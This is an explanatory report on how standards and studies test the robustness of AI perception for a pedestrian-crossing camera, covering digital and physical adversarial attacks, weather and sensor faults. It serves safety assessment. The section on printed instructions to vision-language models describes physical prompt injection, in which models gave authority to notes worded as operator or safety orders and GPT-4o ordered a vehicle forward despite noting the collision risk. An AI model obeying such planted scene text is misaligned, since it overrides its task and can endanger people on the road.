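1. The tester and the party requesting the test agree on the pictures, the corruptions, the attacks and all the settings.
2. The tester runs the unaltered pictures through the service to measure its accuracy. There should be at least 10,000 of them.
3. The tester applies each corruption to each picture and runs the pictures again.
4. The tester does the same with each adversarial attack.
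5. The tester writes a report that contains the settings and results and enables the other party to repeat the test.

IEEE uses "corruption" to mean a change to an image, such as noise, blur, snow, frost, fog or compression. One type, the mask, hides a random part of the image, which roughly imitates mud on the lens but not a deliberately placed sticker. The standard also covers "style transfer", in which software redraws a photograph in the style of a painter such as Picasso, though this seems of little use for testing a system that operates at a crossing.

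Software generates all the corruptions, because real-world disturbances "are difficult to control". That is a fair reason, since a tester cannot reproduce the same fog. But the test bypasses the lens and the sensor, so it cannot detect water collecting on the camera's cover when it rains.

#### The attack list

An annex describes 28 attacks that testers "should" try. Twelve are transfer attacks, which the tester designs on another model and then tries on the service. The other 16 are query attacks, in which the tester repeatedly sends altered pictures and learns from the answers. For these, the tester sets a maximum number of queries and reports the attack success rate and the average number of queries.

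This standard is far more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 24029, but all 28 of its attacks alter image files. It describes an adversarial sample as one that the human eye cannot tell from the original, which excludes visible physical attacks such as a patterned jacket. It does not specify a printed size, distance or lighting for any attack.

The list is also optional in practice. The annex is informative, and the parties decide which attacks to include, how large each perturbation can be and how severe each corruption is. Two services with the same score may therefore have passed very different tests.

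#### Average and worst case

For each attack, robustness is the share of the M pictures that the service still gets right. The standard offers two ways to combine the results across attacks. One is to average the shares. The other, the worst case, counts a picture only if the service gets it right under every attack.

Average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than worst-case accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the detector gets it right under every attack. Suppose a tester runs ten attacks on 10,000 pictures and the detector gets 95% right under each, so the average is 95%. If all ten attacks defeat the detector on the same 500 pictures, the worst case is also 95%. If each attack defeats it on a different 500, the detector fails on 5,000 pictures and the worst case is 50%. An attacker can choose whichever attack works, so the worst case is the better guide to security,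 and a provider that reported only the average could hide a serious weakness.

#### What counts as correct

The most consequential setting is probably the definition of a correct result. When a picture contains several objects, the parties may agree that the service must find all of them or only a minimum number. If the minimum is one and a detector finds only one of four pedestrians on a crossing, its result for that picture still counts as correct.

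For labels, the parties may count a result as correct if the right answer is among the top few. If they accept the top two, a service that gives "empty road" 60% and "pedestrian" 40% counts as correct when a pedestrian is in the road. That may be reasonable for an app that identifies plants, but a traffic light has to act on one answer.

Because the report must include these settings, a road authority can at least learn what the percentages mean. It should also check where the pictures came from, since the standard permits public collections and images gathered from the web. Ten thousand pictures are enough to measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but only for pictures of the same kind. If most of them show people in daylight at eye level, the result is weak evidence of the error rate for a camera pointed down at a street at night.

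### More general documents

DIN (2020) published DIN SPEC 92001-2 in December 2020. A temporary consortium wrote it under a quicker procedure than the one for full standards. It contains requirements for adversarial robustness, which concerns "mathematically optimized perturbations", and for corruption robustness, which concerns naturally occurring noise and unusual data. It is meant for companies in every sector. DIN's summary mentions no specific attack, physical condition, sample size or pass level.

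The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI in general. In 2025, ISO and IEC published Part 2, an overview, as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general standards for software testing, and could help a provider organise its tests. Because it is an overview for every kind of AI, it probably does not include a set of adversarial patches or a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors. ISO and IEC also plan a part on red teaming, in which testers play the role of attackers.

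ISO/IEC 27090, the newest of these documents, was published on 14 October 2026 to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI (ISO, 2026). The consultancy IsecT (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27090*, counts at least a dozen threats, including evasion, with about a page of advice on each. That page has to cover the threat, its consequences, detection and mitigation, which leaves little room for a test procedure or figures. A provider could use the advice to start a threat model for attacks that use stickers or patterned jackets. It would find much less about natural and accidental causes, such as mud, which IsecT notes the standard largely disregards.

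The most important AI security document from ETSI, the third European standards organisation, is EN 304 223, dated December 2025, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Developers must test their systems as part of a security assessment before release, and operators must test them before deployment. The requirements apply to all kinds of AI and do not prescribe adversarial patches, lighting conditions, sample sizes or a maximum attack success rate. A technical report, TR 104 066, describes methods for testing the security of AI but imposes no requirements.

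The Commission has cited neither of the European standards EN 304 223 and EN ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act, so they give no presumption of conformity. A road authority could still require EN 304 223 in a contract, but it would have to add its own test for adversarial patches and its own limit on missed pedestrians.

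## How are physical attacks measured?

The attack tests in published standards use image files. Researchers have also put printed patches, stickers and three-dimensional objects in front of real cameras, and have reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers calculated the rates, though some attacks are also more effective than others.

### What a printed attack has to survive

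Unlike a digital attack, an adversarial pattern on a jacket must still work after printing, on folded cloth and in changing light. The camera then adjusts exposure, removes noise and compresses the image, which can erase fine detail. As the wearer walks, the pattern also changes size and angle in the image.

The jacket also has to keep hiding its wearer over many frames. A person who takes ten seconds to cross the camera's view appears in 100 frames if the camera records ten a second. Many systems include a tracker, software that links detections of the same object across frames and keeps tracking the object for a while when the detector misses it. An attack that works in most frames may therefore still fail.

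### Expectation over transformation

A pattern that someone has optimised for a single photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising the average effect over many viewing conditions. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered object x′ that gives the highest value of

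E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

The terms mean the following:

- x is the object's original surface pattern, and x′ is the altered one.
- t is one viewing condition, such as "ten metres away, 20 degrees to the side, at dusk", and t(x′) is the picture that reaches the model under that condition.
- E is the average over conditions drawn from a distribution T, which fixes the range of conditions and how often each occurs.
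- P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label y that the attacker wants.
- d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts. With λ at zero, appearance doesn't matter.

The logarithm heavily penalises conditions in which the pattern hardly works. Suppose T contains four equally likely views. With pattern A, the wrong label has a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.01 from each of the other three views. With pattern B, it has a probability of 0.5 from all four. The average logarithm is about −3.5 for A and −0.7 for B, so B scores higher under this method. A tester who took photographs only from the front would rank A higher.

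Athalye and colleagues tried the method on two 3D-printed objects, with full access to the classifier. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong object in 31 and as a baseball in ten. The baseball's attack success rate is therefore 59% if only the attackers' chosen label counts and 90% if any wrong label does.

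The distribution T matters as much to a tester as to an attacker, because a measured success rate is also an average over viewing conditions. For the crossing camera, T should follow from the operating conditions the provider has stated, including the camera's height and its distance from the kerb.

### Road signs, from stickers to commercial cars

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs. They reported a success rate of about 63.5% outdoors at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the test with the same set-up (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, 2023) and got 61.0%, so the result seems reliable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign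 recognition.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these attacks would make a self-driving car run a stop sign, which the results above did not show. They filmed printed attack signs beside a real road in nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames, and fed those rates into a simulator. The simulator ran a complete driving system that tracked the sign, planned and braked. They ran the simulation ten times at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour. The most successful attack had a 71.2% success rate on the detector alone, but the simulated car did not cross the stop line under any attack.

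That 71.2% is less impressive than it looks. It is an average over all nine ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres this detector never found the ordinary sign either. Averaged in the same way, the detector missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers added fewer than five percentage points. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, call this difference the attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the attack − failure rate without it.

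The simulated car stopped because the detector usually recovered in time. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the other detectors still found its attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker retained it. But when Wang and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for the whole driving system, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. A finding of zero violations under older attacks is therefore weak evidence about newer ones.

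#### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS 2025, a security conference. They drove four popular car models at 5 miles per hour past attacked stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they designed the attacks on publicly available detectors and hoped that they would transfer to the cars.

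The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, with three runs each. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models.

Part of the explanation may be memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car display a sign that doesn't exist, one success is enough. If the approach lasts m moments and the attack works with probability f in each, then

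success in hiding a sign = fᵐ

success in faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 50% and five moments, the hiding attack succeeds in about 3% of approaches and the fake sign in about 97%.

Memory doesn't fully explain these results, though. The fourth car no longer stored the stop sign after 20 seconds, yet every attack on it also failed, and the car on which two attacks succeeded was one of those that still stored the sign. The commercial detectors probably also differ from the public ones in ways that stop attacks from transferring.

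The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker. Suppose a car can first detect a sign at 50 metres, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second. At 30 miles per hour, the approach takes under four seconds, and the formula gives a 68% chance that the sign stays hidden throughout. At 5 miles per hour, the approach takes 22 seconds, and the chance falls to 9%. The formula treats each second as independent, which exaggerates the difference. Three runs is also a very small sample, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three in about 6% of tests.

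### One trial, two success rates

The crossing camera has the same problem as the cars. Suppose the controller keeps the traffic at red for 15 seconds once the detector has found someone in three frames in a row. A woman in a patterned jacket takes ten seconds to cross:

| | First second | Next nine seconds | Whole crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames recorded | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Frames in which the detector misses her | 2 | 88 | 90 |

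The jacket has a 90% success rate per frame, but the attack fails when measured per encounter. Eight detections interrupted by only two misses must include at least three in a row, so the controller holds the cars at red until the wearer has crossed.

Now suppose the detector finds her in the same number of frames, but only once per second. The rate per frame is still 90%, but the controller never gets three detections in a row, so the cars may get a green light while she is in the road. A test report that gives only the 90% doesn't distinguish these cases. The assessor also needs the order of the frames and the controller's rule.

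Knowledge of the model changes the figure too. One of the hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues examined has at least four success rates:

| | On the detector it was designed for | Average on six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Success per frame | 87.1% | 38.9% |
| Estimated success per approach | 45.1% | 12.4% |

The estimates per approach were calculated from the memory formula and averaged over ordinary road speeds, without more driving. All four figures are valid, but they measure different things. A provider that wants its camera to look robust would choose 12.4%, while someone promoting the attack would choose 87.1%.

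Some studies give the attacker several attempts. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests attacks on AI models that explain their driving decisions, in two settings. In open-loop tests, the model's decision doesn't affect what it sees next, and the attack succeeds if any one of a set of attempts works. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give a success rate of 64%. In closed-loop tests, which are much closer to what a road authority would want to know, the model drives the simulated car. The car can wander off course even without an attack, so the paper subtracts that ordinary deviation and counts a success only if the excess, averaged over a run of consecutive steps, is above a threshold.

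### Person detectors

*AdvSerial* (2026) is the most relevant recent study for the crossing. It tests printed patterns on people against pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure. The detection rate was 100% for every posture without a pattern, and fell with one to 8.7% for people standing still, 15.8% for those running and 35.6% for those walking.

If each frame were an independent draw at these rates, the controller would get its three detections in a row within 100 frames about 96% of the time for someone walking, but only about 6% of the time for someone standing in the road. The real figures would differ because neighbouring frames look alike, but a test that used only people walking could seriously underestimate the danger.

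The paper also tested the patterns from all directions at a fixed distance of 3 metres, and found that success depended strongly on the direction. A camera on a pole would usually be further away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports its strongest results even closer, at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead, which suits a door camera better than a street camera. The paper ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, which is more than most. Even with 20 trials, if an attack works in 18 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

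*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used cut-out figures instead of people, which keeps the pose the same across photographs. It compared each adversarial patch with a random pattern and with no patch. The detector found the figures less easily as the camera moved away, even without an adversarial patch, so a test without these controls would attribute some of the detector's own failures to the attack. The effect of the adversarial patches also tended to fade with distance, but with large spikes that the paper attributes to factors such as lighting and losses in the camera. A tester who tries only 5, 10 and 15 metres could easily miss the distance at which a patch works best.

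### Lidar and camera fusion

A printed pattern changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it should have little effect on a lidar. Many vehicles combine lidar with cameras, so researchers have designed three-dimensional objects to mislead both. According to *Agent-OBJ* (2026), many earlier attacks on these combined systems assumed unrealistic access to the model or interfered with only one sensor. Its method needs only the detectors' confidence scores, and the paper reports that the resulting objects also work against other systems and from different viewpoints.

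The paper also cites evidence that interference with one sensor can spoil the combined result. The crossing camera's provider therefore can't assume that adding a second sensor will solve the problem. Whether it helps depends on how the software weighs the two sensors when they disagree, so the provider has to test them together as well as separately.

### Printed instructions to vision-language models

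Unlike a conventional pedestrian detector, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words, can read text in a scene and may treat it as instructions. Researchers call an attack that exploits this behavior physical prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets a demanding threat model in which the attacker has no access to the system, doesn't know what the user will ask, and can only place printed text where the camera will record it.

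Three studies have measured such attacks on photographs of real scenes. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested notes placed on a table where a robot arm sorts fruit and vegetables. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested printed text photographed through smart glasses. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs placed in front of a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle ahead of it.

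| Study | Material | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | 63 photographs, 5,670 answers from three models | The plan does what the note asks | 5.0%, 27.0% and 29.4%; 0% with a harmless note |
| Li and colleagues | More than 200 photographs, 12 models, six tasks | The answer meets the attacker's aim, as judged by another model | 0% to 100%, depending on model and task |
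| Burbano and colleagues | Photographs in varied light and positions, two models | The model orders the vehicle to proceed when it should stop | GPT-4o: 88% and 93%, against 4% without a sign. InternVL: 54% and 42%, against 17% |

The attack's success depended heavily on the note's wording. In the fruit-sorting test, notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as orders from an operator, a safety rule or the system itself worked in 57% to 80% of trials on the two more vulnerable models. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning mentioned the note. The model had therefore read the text correctly but given it too much authority, unlike in a patch attack, where a detector misreads the image. In the vehicle test, GPT-4o's response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed because of the sign.

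Many of the 5,670 trials were repeats. Samarakoon and colleagues asked each model the same question about the same photograph ten times with randomness set to zero, so each model faced only 189 different combinations of photograph and command. The note was in the same place on the table in all of them, and the robot arm never moved. Burbano and colleagues also scored the vehicle's decisions photograph by photograph. Their best evidence on a whole system comes from a simulated drone, which always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign but flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs when there was.

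The choice of views matters here as well. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a separate sign for each picture of the landing site, the success rate was 84% on those pictures and 48% on new ones. Signs that they had optimised for several pictures at once scored 73% and 71%. Li and colleagues first established that text worked better at short range, then ran their main test on bright photographs taken within 2 metres. One model failed every time on three of the six tasks under those conditions. (The paper's abstract gives "up to" 60% for real-world settings, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

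These were mostly older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But a provider that replaced the crossing camera's detector with a vision-language model would give attackers a new route that the published tests don't cover. IEEE 3129 does not list this kind of attack, and the European cybersecurity draft would probably cover a readable sign only as model evasion, as it would a large patch.

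### How well do simulated tests predict outdoor results?

Printing patches and photographing people wearing them is slow, so testers would like to do most of the work on a computer. The simplest method is to paste the patch into existing pictures and adjust its size and angle. A more elaborate method is to build a 3D model of the scene from ordinary photographs, attach the patch to a surface in the model and render the scene from new angles.

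Yuan and Zhang compared both with reality. They fixed printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then reproduced the camera position of each photograph on the computer. The model under attack was an image classifier, and the figures below are attack success rates:

| Distance and angle from straight ahead | Real photographs | Pasted patch | Three-dimensional model |
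|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The bottom row understates the error of both methods because errors in the separate rows partly cancel out. In that row, the pasted patch is off by only about six points and the three-dimensional model by less than one. But close up and from the side, the pasted patch predicted success in 60% of views, while the real patch almost never worked.

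The three-dimensional model avoids that mistake but overestimates how well the attack works beyond 3 metres, the range in which street cameras almost always operate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object fills fewer pixels, and they base their main conclusions on shorter distances. They also left out weather, shadows and motion blur. A provider could still use such a model to find promising angles for an attack, then check them with a real jacket at the real distance.

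Results for other kinds of attack are more encouraging. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) concludes that simulation can effectively replace physical tests of objects designed to mislead a lidar. This is plausible because a lidar measures shape and distance, so a simulator doesn't have to reproduce ink or the colour of the light.

Printed words also seem to carry over well from digital tests to physical ones. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Digitally added text had much the same effect as real handwriting. Words don't depend on exact pixel values, so they can still work after printing and in poor light as long as the model can read them. But they too stop working from far enough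 away. In Li and colleagues' tests with smart glasses, the success rate on the most vulnerable model fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres, and on GPT-4o from 26% to zero. A sign with larger letters would presumably work from further away, so anyone testing printed instructions has to report the letter size as well as the distance.

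## How are weather, light and sensor faults tested?

To test how well the crossing camera works in fog, the provider can add artificial fog to existing pictures, record in real fog, or hire a facility that makes fog. Adding fog with software is cheap and exactly repeatable, but the result may not affect a detector the way real fog does. Recording in real fog avoids that problem, but the provider has to wait for fog and can't control how thick it is or who walks through it. A facility can produce real water droplets at a measured density, but only over a short distance and with a few staged scenes.

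### Corruptions added by software

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind. It applies 15 types of corruption to ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. Some imitate weather, such as snow and fog, and others imitate sensor faults, such as a lens out of focus, noise in low light, or wrong pixel values caused by bit errors. The classifiers compared in the paper are outdated, but testers still use its corruptions and scoring method.

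The corruption error of a model f on corruption type c is

CE(c) = Σₛ E_f(s, c) / Σₛ E_ref(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the share of pictures that a model gets wrong at severity s, and "ref" is a reference model, in this case the early classifier AlexNet. The division stops the hardest types of corruption from dominating the result. Averaging CE(c) over all 15 types gives the mean corruption error.

Here is a smaller example with two types and three severities:

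| Errors | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, reference model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 180 |
| Fog, new model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 90 |
| Noise, reference model | 35% | 50% | 65% | 150 |
| Noise, new model | 30% | 45% | 60% | 135 |

The new model's corruption error is 90/180 = 50% for fog and 135/150 = 90% for noise, so its mean corruption error is 70%. A figure below 100% means the model makes fewer errors than the reference model.

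But the new model might simply be better at everything. Suppose the reference model gets 30% of the unaltered pictures wrong and the new one gets 10% wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative version subtracts each model's figure from its entries before dividing. This gives 60/90 = 67% for fog and 105/60 = 175% for noise, a mean of 121%. The new model makes fewer errors in every row, but on average it loses more accuracy when the picture gets worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real classifiers. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, while robustness appeared to decline by the relative measure. The plain error rate matters more for pedestrians' safety, because a miss can hurt someone however well the detector does on sunny days.

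The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over a flat photograph. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and newer simulators reproduce this with the formula

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

J is the pixel's value without fog, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the fog's density. As d grows, t shrinks towards zero and the object fades into the fog.

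### Recordings in real weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes only. They then tested them on real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. The main score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects without inventing others, over a range of confidence thresholds. The results for YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, were:

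| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, average of cars, buses, trucks and people | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Score, people only | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Share of people found | 55% | 45% | 42% | 47% | 36% |

The detector found noticeably fewer people in fog. The top row does not show this drop because a higher score for buses offset it, and the foggy pictures contained only 23 buses.

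Averaging over weather conditions hides even more. Mahin and colleagues divide a detector's average score in four bad conditions by its score in clear weather. The two-stage detector Faster R-CNN had the highest ratio, 0.80, which they label "moderately robust", although it lost half its score at night. It scored below YOLO11m in every condition and ranked first only because its ratio was calculated from a lower clear-weather score. Night counts for a quarter of the average, although a street crossing is dark for roughly half the hours in a year. A provider should therefore set a separate minimum score for each condition.

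YOLO11m's largest drop, 91%, was for trucks at night, but the night pictures contained only 22 trucks, of which it detected five. The clear pictures also came from a different collection than the others, so some of each drop may be due to different roads or cameras. Such differences presumably also explain why the detector did better on buses in fog than in clear weather.

Average precision can also miss a failure that matters at the crossing, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores rather than their size. If fog lowered every score by 0.2, the average precision would stay the same, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss a pedestrian it had previously scored at 0.6. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that studies of weather usually report average precision instead of results at the threshold the deployed system would use.

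The same paper points out that the real test sets are small. One of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 pictures. Fog is hard to predict and fewer people go out in it, so recordings are hard to plan and contain few pedestrians. Recordings also tend to lack a measurement of visibility, so a provider that reports a pass "in real fog" may have tested at a visibility of 40 metres or 400. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives this missing measurement as a reason for using artificial fog instead.

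### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

How well artificial corruptions stand in for real bad weather depends on the type of weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, on both. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores lined up perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relation.

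Average performance across all the corruptions correlated fairly well with performance in real conditions (0.76). The correlation between artificial and real snow was higher (0.87), although the images look different to a person. It was only 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between changed brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog (0.68) better than artificial fog did. Even a high correlation only helps a buyer choose between models, and a road authority can't use it to work out how many people a detector will miss when it snows.

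Those corruptions were the simple ones from ImageNet-C, but more realistic fog did not solve the problem in a later test. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a fog simulator that takes distance into account. In 440 comparisons, people judged its fog more realistic than an older simulator's 93% of the time. Detectors trained on this fog did better in artificial fog than a detector trained without fog. But on 1,140 pictures of real fog, they scored 0.063 and 0.059, slightly below the other detector's 0.065. All three scores are very low, partly because the pictures came from a different region and camera.

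If a provider trains its detector on simulated fog and then tests it with the same simulator, the reported result may reflect how well the detector has learned the simulator rather than how well it works in real fog.

Testers can at least check that the severity of simulated weather is plausible. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until certain image measurements fall within the range found in real photographs. *CrowdCC* acknowledges that this checks only appearance, not whether the ranking of models would carry over to real weather.

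### Fog chambers and rain tracks

Cerema, a French public agency, runs a full-scale facility in Clermont-Ferrand where operators control visibility, fog droplet size and rain intensity. Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2020) describe two types of artificial fog produced there, with different droplet sizes.

One experiment in this chamber is close to the kind of test needed for the crossing camera. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* reports how well YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, found 100 different pedestrians. The area under the precision-recall curve, a score closely related to average precision, was 0.90 in clear air, 0.85 at a visibility of 23 metres and 0.27 at 10 metres. Testing in fog only at 23 metres would have shown little effect.

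Carrying a large object, such as a cardboard box or an open umbrella, also lowered scores. Pedestrians with one scored 0.83 in clear air, while those without one scored 0.89 in the medium fog, so a provider that tests only people with empty hands could miss a bigger problem than the fog. Scores from groups of two pedestrians varied by about 30%, and it took groups of about 15 to bring the variation below 10%. On this basis, the paper criticises road-vehicle tests that rely on a single standard dummy.

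At the medium setting, visibility in the chamber drifted between 19 and 26 metres. Under a stricter matching rule, the detector's score rose from 0.50 in the thickest of this fog to 0.64 in the thinnest. The chamber's operators can measure this drift and state the uncertainty, which nobody can do for natural fog on a road. They also added simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear pictures. The detector scored about 10% lower on these than in the chamber, so the simulation overstated the fog's effect here.

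Rain tests need more space, and *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from an outdoor track in Germany where sprinklers produce 10, 25 or 50 millimetres of rain per hour. The heaviest rain covers only 28 metres, and the lightest covers 112. Because of wind, the measured intensity at the lightest setting varied between 8 and 14 millimetres per hour over the first 80 metres, then fell below 2. The cars, cyclists and pedestrians stayed in fixed positions, so these recordings can't show whether a detector stops detecting someone partway across the road.

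*Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings from an indoor hall, with visibility and rainfall measured for each image. Fadl, Schön and colleagues used the recordings to test two current detectors, YOLO11 and DETR. Mahin and colleagues also tested both types, but in uncontrolled weather.

### From operating conditions to test conditions

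"Suitable for use in fog" isn't something anyone can test. The provider has to turn each condition in its instructions into a quantity, a level and a distance. For the crossing camera, that might look like this:

| Stated condition | What to measure | Possible test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility distance | 50 m, with people up to 20 m away |
| Heavy rain | Millimetres per hour | 50 mm/h, with water on the camera's cover |
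| Night | Light on the crossing, in lux | Street lighting with one lamp out |
| Normal wear | Dirty or scratched share of the cover | The cover just before its monthly cleaning |

Visibility has a precise meaning. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with fog at about 165, 100 and 50 metres, defines it as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. With the fog formula above, the contrast left at distance d under visibility V is therefore

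0.05^(d/V).

Contrast in fog depends on distance as well as visibility, so a fog test is of little use unless it states how far the pedestrians stood from the camera. A pedestrian 20 metres away would keep about 70% of her contrast at a visibility of 165 metres, 55% at 100 metres, 30% at 50 metres and 7% at 23 metres, which is the visibility in the French chamber's medium fog. In that same fog, a pedestrian 5 metres away would keep 52%.

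The levels should reach the edge of the stated range and go slightly past it. Beyond the edge, the test should check whether the system detects the loss of visibility and holds the cars at red. Three levels for each of the four conditions make 81 combinations, without varying clothing or posture, so the tester also needs a rule for choosing among them. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has adopted part of this approach. Its 2026 protocol varies the speed and position of the target and adds night and visual clutter, according to *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*.

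Dirt and wear are the easiest conditions to test physically and, for fixed cameras, perhaps the most neglected. A tester can put an old camera's scratched cover on a new camera and repeat the clear-weather test.

### Measuring the sensor before the AI

Fog can keep a pedestrian out of the data that a lidar sends to the AI. Droplets near the sensor send back a strong early echo of its laser pulse, while the echo from the pedestrian behind them gets weaker. Typical lidars pass on only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction, so the pedestrian's echo may be discarded.

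Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how much information is lost when a commercial lidar discards weaker echoes. They released artificial fog in front of parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres away and recorded the full signal. In the hardest condition, where the fog cut the object's echo to less than 40% of its normal strength, that echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the rays that should have hit an object. Training on the lidar's usual output would not recover the rest. The experiment used one experimental lidar, and other designs may behave differently. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021) compared four lidar technologies in the same artificial rain and fog, and the results depended on the sensor.

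Engineers can also score the sensor's output without running a detector. For example, in *Sensor Calibration and Data Analysis of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Behret, Kushtanova and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of camera images (how much information they contain) and counted usable lidar points in fog and rain. If both the sensor's score and the detector's score fall in fog, the provider may need a different sensor. If only the detector's score falls, more training might be enough.

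A standard for this first step is on its way, at least for lidars on road vehicles. The draft, ISO/DIS 13228, is ISO's *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026). Voting on it closed in June, according to the Albanian standards body's record of the ISO project. The draft describes tests for 17 properties, from range and field of view to false points around shiny objects. The range test works as follows:

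1. The tester sets up a flat, dark target that reflects 10% of the light, facing the lidar, in bright light.
2. The tester moves it away in steps and records the lidar's output at each distance.
3. At each distance, the tester divides the number of correct points on the target by the number that should be there. This is the probability of detection.
4. The lidar's range is the distance at which this probability reaches a set percentage.

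The draft leaves that percentage and the size of the steps blank. Suppose a lidar returns 36 of 40 expected points at 100 metres and 9 of 18 at 150 metres. Its range is 100 metres if the tester requires 90% of the points, or 150 metres if the tester requires 50%. Either result would follow the draft, provided the report states the required percentage.

More surprisingly, the draft's range test requires visibility of more than 20 kilometres, and its test for false points excludes those caused by precipitation, spray or dust. A lidar could do well in every test and still detect almost nothing in fog. It makes sense to start with clear air, since a tester needs a baseline before measuring a loss, but the draft has no follow-up test in bad weather. Manufacturers, who know the technology best but also have products to sell, have strongly influenced the draft. Butcher (2022), in *Hesai heads up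 lidar ISO test method working group*, reported that the lidar maker Hesai led the early work, with the car supplier Valeo as deputy.

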